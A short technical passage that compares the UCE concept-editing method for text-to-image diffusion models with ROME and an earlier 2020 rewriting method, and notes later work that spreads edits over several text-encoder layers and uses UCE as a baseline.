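UCE is closer to the 2020 method than ROME is in one respect, because it copies its new value from the network's own output for something else, as the 2020 method copied a hat from a rider. It drops the exact constraint and the selection of places in a picture. For a single concept, the solution is still a rank-one change along C₀⁻¹c, with C₀ built from the preserved words.

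*Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) took up MEMIT's other idea, spreading its changes over several feed-forward layers of the text encoder, which processes the prompt. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), this method can make more than 1,000 changes at once. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) still uses UCE as a baseline, partly because UCE's formula doesn't depend on a particular image model design.
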